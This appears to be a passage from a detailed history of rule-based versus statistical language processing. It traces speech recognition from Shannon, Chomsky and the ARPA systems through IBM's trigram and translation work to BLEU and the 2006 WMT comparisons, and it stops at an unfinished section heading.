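# Rule-Based and Statistical Language Processing, and the Bitter Lesson

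## Rules, probabilities and the American speech contest, up to 1976

Rule-based and statistical language processing are two ways to make computers handle human language. A rule-based program analyses or produces language with grammars, dictionaries and rules that experts write. A statistical program uses probabilities estimated from a corpus, a collection of text or recorded speech. From the 1970s to the 2000s the two camps competed, first over speech recognition (turning spoken sentences into written words) and later over translation, and the statistical side prevailed in both. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton used the speech case as evidence for the "Bitter Lesson", the claim that general methods which exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge.

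### One uncertain word

In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give the example of a listener who cannot make out whether a speaker said "till Bob rings", "tell Bob rings", "till Bob brings" or "tell Bob brings".

Suppose the sentence began with "wait". A linguist could write one rule that allows a clause with "till" after "wait" but not a second verb such as "tell", and another that requires "brings" to have an object. Only "wait till Bob rings" satisfies both rules. The program needs no statistics, and the rules work even if no one has said the sentence before.

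A statistical program would choose between "till" and "tell" by counting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "wait till" occurs 90 times in the corpus and "wait tell" once. If the sound alone favours "tell" by 3 to 1, the program combines the two ratios, and "till" still comes out ahead by 30 to 1. The program does not represent clauses or objects. It can weigh weak evidence of one kind against strong evidence of another, which a yes-or-no rule cannot do, but with raw counts it cannot choose if neither pair of words occurs in the corpus.

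### Shannon, Chomsky and Pierce

Models of this sort go back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who treated English as a Markov process in 1948. In a Markov process, the probability of the next item depends only on the current state, which here is the last word or last few words. To produce a sample, Shannon opened a book at random, picked a word, read on from another page until the same word appeared, wrote down the word that followed it, and repeated the process with the new word. One result began "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer". It makes no sense as a whole, but any two neighbouring words could appear together in English, and basing each choice on more of the preceding words makes the output more like real English.

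Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) argued that a longer memory would never be enough. A finite-state device has a fixed number of states, and its current state is all it retains from earlier words. In English, "if" goes with a later "then" and "either" with a later "or", and a speaker may put one such pair inside another, as in "if either Ann calls or Bob rings, then we leave". The device must keep track of every pair still open. English grammar sets no limit on the nesting, so any fixed number of states will be too few for some sentences, and English is therefore not a finite-state language.

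Chomsky also argued that probability was the wrong thing to measure. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsensical but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. English speakers recognize the difference at once, but in 1957 it was safe to assume that no one had ever said either string, so a model that relied on past occurrences would rule out both. The argument is decisive against raw counts, but less clearly so against a model that can estimate the probability of a string absent from its data. Chomsky was also asking what speakers know about their language, whereas an engineer whose system had to choose between "till" and "tell" could use a false theory of English if it led to accurate choices.

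John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, thought the engineers would fail too. He made his case in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither speech recognition?", which Furui (2015) summarises in a Japanese retrospective of the same title. Pierce argued that people hear very little of what others say to them and supply much of the rest from memory. On a noisy train, for example, native speakers can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. A general speech recogniser would therefore need the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker. Pierce also called the research a deception and a waste of money, and said that its practitioners were having experiences when they should have been doing experiments. According to Furui, the letter led Bell to halt its own speech recognition research for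 some years.

Pierce was right that listeners guess constantly. His conclusion that a machine must understand is more doubtful, because it assumes that only understanding can produce good guesses. Counting how often "wait till" appears in a corpus provides a kind of guess without any understanding.

### The ARPA project and Hearsay-I

The large American project that followed tried instead to supply the understanding, for one narrow subject at a time. In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a five-year programme in speech understanding, and ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded it. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, recall that Newell's group wanted to use many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from the acoustic signal up to meaning.

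Under the program's unusually specific targets, a system should by 1976 accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room with a good microphone, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and less than 10% semantic error. A wrong word did not count as a semantic error unless the system misunderstood the request. The planners allowed "a highly artificial syntax and highly constrained task", as Erman and colleagues list the terms, and asked for only "a moderate chance of success".

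The systems that matter most here came from Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, and he describes them in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Hearsay-I, which the group demonstrated in June 1972, divided the work among separate modules for sound, syntax and meaning. Each module proposed words or checked the others' proposals, and the modules communicated through a shared store of hypotheses called a blackboard. The program used best-first search, extending whichever partial sentence scored highest and going back to another if that one failed. For spoken chess, the meaning module was a chess program that listed the legal moves in the current position, so that the recogniser could discard any others.

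### Dragon and the hidden Markov model

James Baker, a doctoral student in the same department, replaced the modules with one mathematical object. *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) explains the idea with a language of only two sentences, "What did you see?" and "Where did you go?". Each sentence is a path through a network of words. Each word is then replaced by its sounds, and each sound by its acoustic parts, so that the "t" of "what" becomes a pause followed by a release of air. A state is a position in this network, such as that pause. The recogniser cannot observe the state, so it has to infer the speaker's path from twelve acoustic measurements taken every hundredth of a second.

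This is a hidden Markov model: a sequence of unseen states, each producing observable output with some probability. It needs two sets of numbers. Write a(i, j) for the probability of moving from state i to state j, and b(j, y) for the probability that state j produces the measurement y. The score of the best path that ends in state j at time t is then

best(t, j) = max over i of [ best(t − 1, i) × a(i, j) ] × b(j, y at time t)

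The program computes this for every state at every time step, records which i gave the maximum, and at the end traces these records backwards to recover the words. It keeps one best path per state instead of listing whole sentences, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the utterance, even though the program abandons no path early.

Chomsky's argument about finite-state devices applies to such a network, and Huang and colleagues say that linguists and artificial intelligence researchers both doubted it for reasons of this kind. They answer that Baker was approximating language, not claiming that it is a Markov process. Where the past matters, the designer uses separate states to record it. In the two-sentence example, the words "did you" appear twice in the network, once after "what" and once after "where", so the state records which question is being asked. Baker also argued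 that in noisy speech, almost any sequence of sounds could come from almost any sentence with some small probability, so the accuracy of the probabilities matters much more than the exact boundary of the grammatical sentences. This doesn't refute Chomsky's argument, but it explains why an engineer might not worry about the limits of finite-state devices.

Reddy gives an average sentence error of 69% for Hearsay-I and 51% for Dragon, which ran roughly 5 to 10 times slower. These averages match a test that Baker reports in more detail, on 102 utterances from one talker across five tasks. The experimenters had switched off Hearsay-I's module for meaning because Dragon had nothing equivalent. Dragon got more whole sentences right on only two tasks, chess and a medical interview; the systems tied on two others, and Hearsay-I was slightly ahead on the desk calculator. Dragon got 83% of single words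 right, against 55% for Hearsay-I, and led on all five tasks. On chess, where the group had trained Hearsay-I carefully, Reddy reports a sentence error of only 21% for it, lower than Dragon's 32% in Baker's test, though not necessarily on the same recordings. The test therefore favours Dragon's search over Hearsay-I's, but it is poor evidence on whether knowledge of the subject helps.

The version of Dragon in this test was not very statistical either. It had the form of a statistical system, but most of its probabilities were not yet estimated from data. Baker's thesis describes a procedure for estimating them, but the working program did not use it. Baker wrote the grammars by hand, gave equal probability to every route into a given point in the grammar, and gave every sound the same 0.9 chance of continuing for another hundredth of a second. The program used recorded speech only for its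 reference samples of each sound, which Baker picked by hand from 50 training sentences.

### Hearsay-II and Harpy

Carnegie Mellon's final systems developed the two designs differently. Hearsay-II kept the blackboard but enlarged it, with levels for sounds, syllables, words and phrases, and used a scheduler to choose which module to run next. Erman and colleagues trace how it processed the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?". After "are", the grammar allowed 292 next words, and a check against the sound rejected 277 of them. The program then switched to "and Feldman" at the other end of the sentence, because it looked more promising, and worked backwards through "Feigenbaum" and "by" until the two pieces met.

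Another student, Bruce Lowerre, built Harpy. He compared Hearsay-I with Dragon to find out which design choices had mattered. Harpy, described in his thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), kept Dragon's single network but dropped the transition probabilities, the a(i, j) in the formula above. This probably did little harm, since Dragon's had been uniform defaults. Harpy's syntax came from the same hand-specified grammar that Hearsay-II used, and hand-written rules described how sounds change where two words meet. Harpy also learned from recordings, using semi-automatic methods to derive its reference templates for sounds and its pronunciations of words.

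A compiler program turned all this into a network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours of computer time. Recognition was then fairly simple. Harpy moved through the utterance from left to right, scored the remaining paths, and discarded any that fell more than a set amount behind the best one, a method called beam search. It ran more slowly in ambiguous stretches because more paths survived. Typically it had to match only about 3% of the nodes, whereas Dragon had examined them all. The drawback of beam search is that it can discard the correct path early and has no way to recover it.

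By Reddy's figures, Harpy made 3% word errors and 5% semantic errors on the 1,011-word task, comfortably beating the target. Erman and colleagues reproduce the final comparison, which also covers Bolt Beranek and Newman's HWIM and a system from the System Development Corporation (SDC). The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point.

| System | Test sentences | Branching factor | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
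|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 33 (46 with a looser grammar) | 9% (26%) | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

HWIM and SDC were tested with much looser grammars, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would have done on Harpy's task. Hearsay-II's 9% is two sentences out of 22. Reddy reports 16% for it on about 100 sentences of training data.

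Harpy and Hearsay-II offer the only clean comparison, because they shared a task, a grammar and test data. Erman and colleagues attribute Harpy's greater accuracy mainly to its efficiency, which let it keep considering doubtful paths for longer. They also credit better rules for the joins between words and more tuning, which was possible because test runs took little computation. They expected Harpy's network to have trouble holding more complex kinds of knowledge, but noted that falling computing costs would make larger networks feasible. Harpy won by searching more of the possibilities with less computation, and its win does not show that statistics beat rules, because both systems used the same hand-written grammar.

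### Who won?

Frederick Jelinek, who took over IBM's speech group in 1972, disagreed with the official result. In his 2009 lecture *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, he calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the recognisers and Harpy only the best of the rest, which he describes as relying on templates and hand-written rules. He gives no figures, and the published ones suggest otherwise. The version of Dragon that Baker tested handled at most 194 words and got about half its sentences right. Jelinek's remark is much easier to defend as a judgement about which design had a future, though he was hardly neutral, having hired Baker at IBM.

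Jelinek also seems to misremember the task. He calls it "Resource Management" and prints sample sentences about ships and ports. Reddy, and Erman and colleagues, who built the systems, describe the task as document retrieval, which fits the question about Feigenbaum and Feldman. Resource Management was a naval task that the agency used in the late 1980s, and Jelinek probably confused the two.

Participants' accounts differ on what kind of system Harpy was. Reddy wrote in an early account that the systems after Dragon did not use the Markov model, which would mean that Harpy won the contest without Markov probabilities. In 2014 Huang and colleagues, including both Baker and Reddy, classed Dragon and Harpy as hidden Markov systems, in contrast to Hearsay, which would mean that Harpy won with Dragon's approach. The thesis supports an intermediate description, in which Harpy kept the network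 and search of a statistical system but dropped the transition probabilities.

IBM attended the project's meetings but did not compete. According to a footnote by Erman and colleagues, its group aimed to recognise speech with little help from the tight limits on syntax, meaning and task that every ARPA system used.

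## IBM's statistical method and the remark about firing linguists, 1972–1994

IBM had a commercial reason to work on speech. Jelinek recalls that the company feared computers would soon be powerful enough for every existing use, and that someone suggested speech recognition because it would require a great deal of computing. Xiaochang Li, a communication scholar at Stanford, emphasizes this motive in the 2026 history *Divination Engines*. According to Green's (2026) review of the book, Li argues that IBM adopted data-hungry methods before it had the data to run them, and that the methods then drove the demand for data.

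The group started in 1972 with a recogniser from an IBM laboratory in Raleigh, North Carolina. Church and Mercer (1993) describe how it worked in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*. Mercer had joined the group in its first year. Hand-tuned rules turned the sound into a string of labels, roughly one per speech sound, but often missed short sounds or split long ones. A second stage searched a small artificial grammar for the sentence that best matched the labels, using bonuses and penalties that the engineers had also set by hand. The recogniser got 35% of test sentences right.

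### The noisy channel

Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, and they restated the problem in its terms. The speaker intends a string of words, W. Speaking and recording act like a noisy telephone line, which turns W into a sound, A. The recogniser has only A and looks for the most probable W. By Bayes' rule,

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W). This is the noisy-channel model. The acoustic model, P(A|W), is the probability that these words would produce this sound. The language model, P(W), is the probability that anyone would say these words. Engineers can estimate the acoustic model from transcribed recordings and the language model from ordinary text, which is much easier to collect.

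Church and Mercer point out that "writer" and "rider" sound almost the same in many American accents, yet listeners who hear "Joe is a rider of novels" take the word to be "writer". In an invented example, the odds from the sound alone are 3 to 2 for "rider", but the language model makes "writer of novels" 100 times as probable as "rider of novels". The combined odds for "writer" are then 2/3 × 100, or about 67 to 1. If the sentence had ended in "horses", a recogniser could have chosen "rider" for the same sound.

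### Training in place of tuning

The formula's results depend on how accurate its probabilities are. Most of the probabilities in Baker's Dragon had been uniform defaults, but IBM estimated its own from recordings. Its program started with guessed values, used them to calculate how probable each hidden state was at each moment of a recorded sentence, recalculated the values from the result, and repeated these steps.

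Two members of the group had spent several weeks setting the starting values by hand. With those values alone, the search was so slow that the program finished only 10 of 100 test sentences and got 2 of them right. After training on 200 sentences, it got 77 of the 100 right. The group then began removing the speech experts' work to see how the program would do without it.

| Version | Sentences correct |
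|---|---|
| Original Raleigh system, tuned by hand | 35% |
| Trained, with pronunciation rules and dictionary | 82–83% |
| Trained, with one fixed pronunciation per word | 75% |
| Trained, with each word's spelling as its pronunciation | 43% |

The last version initially assumed that people pronounce every letter of "through", and learned from the recordings that "g" and "h" are often silent. It still beat the original. By the summer of 1977 the group had also replaced the hand-tuned rules that cut the sound into segments, and the system got 95% of sentences right, compared with 73% with those rules.

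Church and Mercer conclude that training is better than guessing, and the figures support them. Some expert knowledge was still useful. Performance fell by about 8 points without the pronunciation rules, and by another 32 without the dictionary. But the experts did badly at judging numerically how much each piece of evidence should count.

"There is no data like more data" later became a slogan of the field, and Huang and colleagues use it as a heading. It did not hold in this experiment, where accuracy reached 85% after 600 training sentences and was slightly lower after 800 and 1,070. The test sentences came from a tiny grammar, and a small model learns all it can from such material sooner than it would from ordinary English.

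### Trigrams and unseen words

Until about 1978 the group worked with artificial sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." It knew P(W) exactly, because it had the grammar that generated them. When it turned to real office correspondence, it needed a language model for English. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, had said "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", but according to Jelinek he never did. At the suggestion of the computer scientist John Cocke, the group used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it:

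P(W) ≈ P(w1, w2) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × P(w4 | w2, w3) × …

The simplest estimate is a ratio of counts. If "all of" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and "all of the" 400 times, the probability of "the" after "all of" is 0.4.

Church and Mercer illustrate the trigram model with "We need to resolve all of the important issues", a fragment from 90 million words of IBM correspondence. The model ranks "to" first after "we need" and "the" first after "all of", but ranks "resolve" only 85th and "important" 657th. It best predicts short words that are hard to hear, so it helps most where the acoustic model needs it.

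A trigram that never occurs in the corpus has a ratio of zero. This makes the probability of any sentence containing it zero, so the recogniser can never choose that sentence. Unseen trigrams are common even with a very large corpus. In *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, Berger, Brown and colleagues counted about 75.3 million different trigrams in IBM's later training text. Of these, 53.7 million appeared exactly once, so new text was bound to contain many others that had not appeared at all.

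IBM's remedy was smoothing by interpolation, which mixes the trigram frequency with the frequencies of shorter sequences:

P(w3 | w1, w2) = 0.6 × f(w3 | w1, w2) + 0.3 × f(w3 | w2) + 0.1 × f(w3)

Suppose the weights, which must add up to 1, are 0.6 for the trigram, 0.3 for the word pair and 0.1 for the single word. If the trigram never occurs in the counted text, its last word follows the one before it 2% of the time, and that word makes up 0.1% of all words, the estimate is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061, which is small but not zero. Engineers choose the weights that best predict text they have kept out of the counts, because the trigram would always look best on the counted text.

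Smoothing answers Chomsky's objection to raw counts, but it does not by itself show that the model would rank an unseen grammatical sentence above an unseen ungrammatical one.

### Perplexity and Tangora

The group also needed a way to measure how hard a recognition task was. ARPA's contestants had used the average branching factor, which Jelinek calls a "false measure". If a grammar alternates between allowing 64 equally likely words and allowing only one, its average branching factor is 32.5, although half the words involve no choice. IBM's measure, perplexity, is 2 to the power H, where H is the average uncertainty per word in bits. In this grammar the uncertainty alternates between 6 bits and 0, so H is 3 and the perplexity is 8, the same as if every choice were among 8 equally likely words.

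Jelinek put the perplexity of IBM's artificial grammar at about 7 and that of the ARPA contest's grammar at only 2. The second figure is doubtful because he seems to confuse the contest's task with a later one.

The same measure can compare language models on a given text, and a lower value is better. Church and Mercer report an uncertainty of 1.76 bits per character for a trigram model of English, against Shannon's estimate of 1.25 for people. The model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely characters, compared with 2.4 for people. People evidently used something in English that the trigram model did not capture, as Pierce would have expected.

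IBM combined these parts in Tangora, a dictation system named after a typist who managed 147 words a minute at a 1923 business show. It had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and Jelinek says the group had it running in essentially real time by 1984, as it had promised IBM's management. Users had to pause between words, and the group trained the acoustic model separately for each speaker. IBM gave up the connected speech that the ARPA systems accepted so that Tangora could handle the sentences people in an office actually wrote.

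### Sphinx and the DARPA tests

IBM taught its methods in courses in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986. American government funding did much to spread them further. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits Charles Wayne of DARPA, as ARPA was called for most of this period, with restarting that funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. Research groups would work on the same data and score their results the same way. One shared corpus, Resource Management, was released in 1988, and within months every paper that reported recognition results at the field's main conference had used it.

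Carnegie Mellon, where Reddy's group had built Hearsay, now also adopted hidden Markov models. Its Sphinx system of 1987 removed two of Tangora's restrictions by accepting continuous speech and working for people whose voices it had not trained on. Huang and colleagues, who include Reddy, say the key was training the models on far more speech from many different people. A successor, Sphinx-II, had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation.

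Church and Mercer quote the editors of a standard collection of papers, who wrote in 1990 that rule-based recognisers had had "only limited success" and that most successful large systems were statistical. Church and Mercer also noticed that most of the collection's rule-based papers came from universities and most of the data-intensive ones from industry. They suggest that some university researchers may have written rules because they could not afford data-intensive methods.

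In a passage that Green quotes, Li argues that statistical programs later spread through language processing in general less because they were the most effective than because they were "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively". That may well be part of the reason, but it cannot explain IBM's results of the 1970s, when the group compared trained and hand-tuned versions of its own recogniser.

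### "Every time I fire a linguist"

Jelinek is best known outside the field for joking that his speech recogniser got better "every time I fire a linguist". Neither the date nor the wording is settled. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, places the remark at a 1985 workshop and quotes him as saying "phonetician/linguist" rather than "linguist". Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* cites a textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, in which Jelinek recalls saying "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" at a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988. Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, says that Jelinek's 2004 slides appear to trace the line to his 1988 paper on judging the quality of grammars.

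Jelinek may have said it on both occasions. In a 2005 article, he wrote that he had probably said something of the kind but had never fired anyone. The version with "leaves" fits the facts better, because the three linguists IBM lent the group in 1972 returned to their own department at about the time the group hired Baker and his wife Janet. If Jelinek had that departure in mind, it had happened about ten years before 1985, and none of these accounts gives recognition scores from before and after it.

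The group's work with linguistics doesn't suggest contempt for it. Jelinek says they were "sure" that a grammar learned from data would improve on the crude trigram model. In 1987 they commissioned the University of Lancaster to build a treebank, a corpus in which people have marked the grammatical structure of each sentence. They were willing to give up some quality for quantity, and they preferred intelligent native speakers to linguistic experts as annotators, on the theory that the mistakes would cancel out. The treebank led to experiments with statistical parsers, programs that work out a sentence's structure. In 1993, though, Church and Mercer still judged parsers less useful than trigrams for predicting what a speaker would say next.

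In 1976, Bahl and Mercer had tried a simpler task, labelling each word with its part of speech by program. Rules alone do surprisingly badly at this. In "I see a bird", a large dictionary lists every word as a possible noun ("I" and "a" as letters, "see" as in the Holy See), and a grammar cannot forbid four nouns in a row, because English has phrases like "city school committee meeting". Counts easily resolve the ambiguity. In one standard corpus of a million words, "see" was a verb 771 times out of 772. The IBM tagger used a hidden Markov model. By 1993, according to Church and Mercer, most statistical taggers labelled at least 95% of words correctly. The IBM group hoped that the parts of speech of the preceding words would improve the language model, but they did not, perhaps because the words themselves already carried most of that information.

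### The same formula for translation

In 1987 the group began to apply its method to translation from French. It used the same formula with new variables, choosing the English sentence E that maximises P(F|E) × P(E), where F is the French sentence. The group modelled translation as if the French writer had thought in English and a noisy channel had garbled the thought into French.

The mathematician Warren Weaver had already proposed treating translation statistically in 1949. When the group submitted its first results to Coling, a leading computational linguistics conference, one reviewer replied in March 1988 that the field had "universally recognized" the approach as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the conference's proceedings for that year contain a paper by the IBM group on statistical translation.

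The system, called Candide, learned from a parallel corpus, in which each sentence is paired with its translation. Most of it came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The corpus does not show which French word matches which English one, so the program had to infer this word alignment. An invented corpus of two pairs, "my dog / mon chien" and "my book / mon livre", illustrates the method. At first every translation is equally probable, and the program splits the credit for each French word equally between the two English words in its pair. "My" collects credit for "mon" twice and for "chien" and "livre" once each, so its probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. "Dog" has 1/2 for "mon" and 1/2 for "chien". On the next pass the program divides the credit for "chien" in proportion to these estimates, and "dog" gets two thirds, up from half. Further passes strengthen the correct pairings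 without using a dictionary.

Berger and colleagues describe five such models of increasing complexity, each starting from the values learned by the one before. The later models add probabilities for how far words move within the sentence and how many French words each English word produces (as when "not" becomes "ne … pas"). The program trained on 2,205,733 sentence pairs, which took about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen workstations, or ten days if all ran continuously.

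### How good was Candide?

ARPA tested Candide against Systran, a commercial rule-based system that some considered the best in the world. The judges were English speakers without special training in translation, according to White, O'Connell and O'Mara in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*. For fluency, they rated how well each sentence read as English, without knowing what it should have meant. For adequacy, they read a professional translation divided into short fragments and rated how much of each fragment's meaning they could find in the computer's version. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

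| System | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |

Candide wrote better English than Systran but kept less of the meaning, roughly as one would expect from a program with a strong model of English and a weaker model of how French corresponds to it. In January 1994 ARPA invited more commercial systems. One of them, XLT, beat Candide on fluency (0.554 to 0.524), adequacy (0.786 to 0.638) and a multiple-choice comprehension test (0.851 to 0.781). Systran came last among the French systems on that test, with 0.684. So Candide was competitive after a few years' work, but it had not beaten the rule-based systems.

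By 1993 it was no longer purely statistical either. Before translating, it put the French through a series of steps that relied partly on hand-written rules:

- It replaced names and numbers with markers, translated them by rule and put them back at the end.
- It reduced verbs to their infinitives plus a tense marker. Otherwise the program had to learn separately that "parle" means "speaks" and that "parlent" means "speak".
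- It changed word order and split contractions to make the two languages more alike. In the training text, "my aunt's pen" became something closer to "the pen of my aunt", to match "le stylo de ma tante".

To find the verbs, Candide used a statistical part-of-speech tagger, so tagging proved useful in translation after disappointing the speech group.

Yorick Wilks, who had worked on meaning-based translation since the 1970s, took these additions as an admission of defeat. In *Developments in MT Research in the US* (1993), he argued that pure statistics had stalled at about 40% of sentences acceptably translated, that Candide had not equalled Systran, and that the group was now adding whatever linguistic knowledge helped. He compared this to the folk tale of stone soup, with the statistics as the stone and other people's linguistic knowledge as the ingredients that gave the soup all its flavour.

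Wilks was right that Candide had become a hybrid, and Berger and colleagues listed better grammatical analysis among their most promising next steps. He was also right that Systran did better than Candide on adequacy, but Candide scored higher on fluency in the published 1993 results. His stone soup charge is harder to assess. In IBM's own test on 100 short sentences, correct translations rose from 45 in 1992 to 62 in 1993, but Berger and colleagues do not separate the effect of the added rules from that of better statistical models. Most of the rules also helped the statistical models by reducing the number of different word forms to count. Candide still learned the translations of ordinary words from the corpus.

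Wilks also doubted that more data would be enough. In "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall", a translator into a language with grammatical gender must decide who fell. The answer depends on knowing what happens to people when soldiers shoot at them, and Wilks could not imagine a serious statistical method that would find the answer. He conceded that a large enough corpus might in principle cover any such case, but thought the amount of text needed was impractical. Few language pairs had anything like the Canadian proceedings, and Systran already translated fairly well between those that did. Still, Wilks thanked IBM for showing that rule-builders had neglected how to acquire their dictionaries and rules automatically.

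## Translation turns statistical, and Chomsky and Norvig disagree about what that shows, 1994–2011

Wilks had objected in 1993 that few pairs of languages had a parallel corpus like the Canadian proceedings. The debates of the European Parliament later provided one for some other pairs. For the contest reported in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, Koehn and Monz (2006) gave every entrant about 690,000 French–English sentence pairs from the debates, 730,000 Spanish–English and 750,000 German–English. Each set was only about a third the size of Candide's, so the gain was in the number of languages rather than the amount of text for each. They also supplied a working statistical translator, which a new group could improve instead of building its own.

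### From words to phrases

Candide's models translated word by word, which fails for expressions like the French "pomme de terre". It means "potato", but word for word it is "apple of earth". Phrase-based systems, which *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025) dates to about 2003, translate longer units. A "phrase" here is any sequence of words, whether or not it is a grammatical unit.

The program first aligns the words in each sentence pair, much as Candide did. It then collects the runs of words that correspond and counts them. If "potato" matches "pomme de terre" in 90 of its 100 occurrences, the program estimates the probability of the French phrase given the English word as 0.9. To translate a new sentence, it divides the sentence into runs it has seen, tries different translations and orders for them, and keeps the version with the highest score. In simplified form, the score of an English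 sentence E for a French sentence F is

score(E) = λ1 × log P(F|E) + λ2 × log P(E) + λ3 × (other evidence, such as how far the phrases have moved)

With λ1 and λ2 set to 1 and λ3 to 0, this is IBM's noisy-channel formula in logarithms. Developers got better results by adjusting the weights. To do so, they translated a set of practice sentences over and over with different weights, producing more translations than human judges could have evaluated.

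### How BLEU works

BLEU, an automatic score that IBM researchers developed, made this possible. It measures how many word sequences a translation shares with human translations of the same text. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, examine a machine translation about a prisoner who "appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane", which ends with the garbled phrase "which will to Miami, Florida".

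Counting punctuation marks as words, this translation has 18 words, of which 15 match a word in at least one of four human translations. So do 10 of its 17 two-word sequences, 5 of its 16 three-word sequences and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root:

BLEU = (15/18 × 10/17 × 5/16 × 3/15)^(1/4) ≈ 0.42

A perfect match scores 1. Output shorter than the human translations loses points, because a program could otherwise score well by printing only the few words most likely to be right. In practice, developers pool the counts over a whole test set.

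BLEU checks word order only within these short sequences. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculate that at least 40,320 rearrangements of the sentence would score about the same, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". They still recommend BLEU for tracking changes to a single system or comparing similar ones.

### The 2005 scores

In an evaluation by NIST (2005), the American standards institute, research groups translated 100 news articles from Arabic and 100 from Chinese into English. Google entered a statistical system. These are the BLEU scores for entrants who kept to a common pool of training data:

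| Source language | Google | Systran |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.5131 (1st of 9) | 0.1079 (7th) |
| Chinese | 0.3531 (1st of 14) | 0.1471 (12th) |

Google also entered a version that could use any public data, and it scored almost the same (0.5137 for Arabic and 0.3516 for Chinese). Google's lead over the other statistical groups therefore did not depend on access to more text.

The huge gap between Google and Systran was measured only by BLEU, and NIST warned that the evaluation was not a test of products. Callison-Burch and colleagues report human scores for seven of the Arabic entries, but not for Systran's. Six of the seven came from phrase-based statistical systems. For the seventh, English speakers who knew no Arabic chose among a computer's alternative phrases and corrected the result. The judges ranked this entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. In one sentence, BLEU gave it no credit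 for "will not attend" where a human translator had "would boycott", or for "interfering" where the translator had "meddling". BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy scores among the six automatic systems, but only 14% when the seventh entry was included.

BLEU can favour statistical systems in several ways. A program trained on one kind of text picks up the exact wording that translators of such text prefer, while a rule-based program may use an equally good synonym. Phrase-based systems also assemble their output from short runs of words in human translations, and BLEU counts short runs of words. Most of the groups had also set their systems' weights to maximise BLEU, the same measure that was used to rank the systems.

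To see how much this mattered, Callison-Burch and colleagues deliberately weakened a French–English system by training it on only 1/64 of the parliamentary corpus, which lowered its BLEU score to just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and scored Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested.

### Systran outside parliament

Koehn and Monz's contest, part of a workshop series known as WMT, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Most of the 14 entrants used phrase-based methods. Systran entered its commercial rule-based system without tuning it to the parliamentary corpus. The organisers tested the programs on parliamentary debates and, without warning, on 29 newspaper-style editorials about politics, economics and science.

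The entrants judged the translations, but not those from their own institutions' systems. They rated fluency and adequacy from 1 to 5, and the organisers subtracted the average rating that the same judge had given to the competing translations of that sentence. A positive score therefore means that a system was rated better than the competition. The table compares Systran with the University of Edinburgh's system, which had the best BLEU score (on a scale of 0 to 100) for German to English.

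| Test text | System | BLEU | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates | Edinburgh | 27.30 (1st of 10) | +0.30 | +0.33 |
| Debates | Systran | 15.86 (10th) | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Editorials | Edinburgh | 18.87 (1st) | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Editorials | Systran | 15.56 (7th to 9th) | +0.30 | +0.21 |

On the editorials, Systran was near the bottom by BLEU but had the highest average adequacy score. Its lead over Edinburgh was within the margin of error, so judges put it in the leading group rather than clearly first. Edinburgh's BLEU score fell by almost a third from the debates to the editorials, while Systran's barely changed. Much of the statistical systems' advantage on the debates seems to have come from learning how people write and translate parliamentary speeches.

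At least once, BLEU ranked Systran as high as human judges did. On editorials translated from English to French, Systran came first both by BLEU, with 25.31, and by adequacy, with +0.50 against +0.09 for the next-best systems. A late Edinburgh entry, which the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation's *Results* page lists without human scores, had a BLEU score of 25.26. Koehn and Monz concluded that statistical systems still did worse than rule-based ones when translating into French or German, which have many more word endings than English. In 2006, the advantage of statistical methods was not yet as clear in translation as in speech recognition.

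Google nevertheless chose statistical translation. Its public translation service had relied on Systran for most languages. The company introduced its own statistical system for Arabic in April 2006 and replaced Systran for the remaining languages in October 2007.

### The field changes its mind

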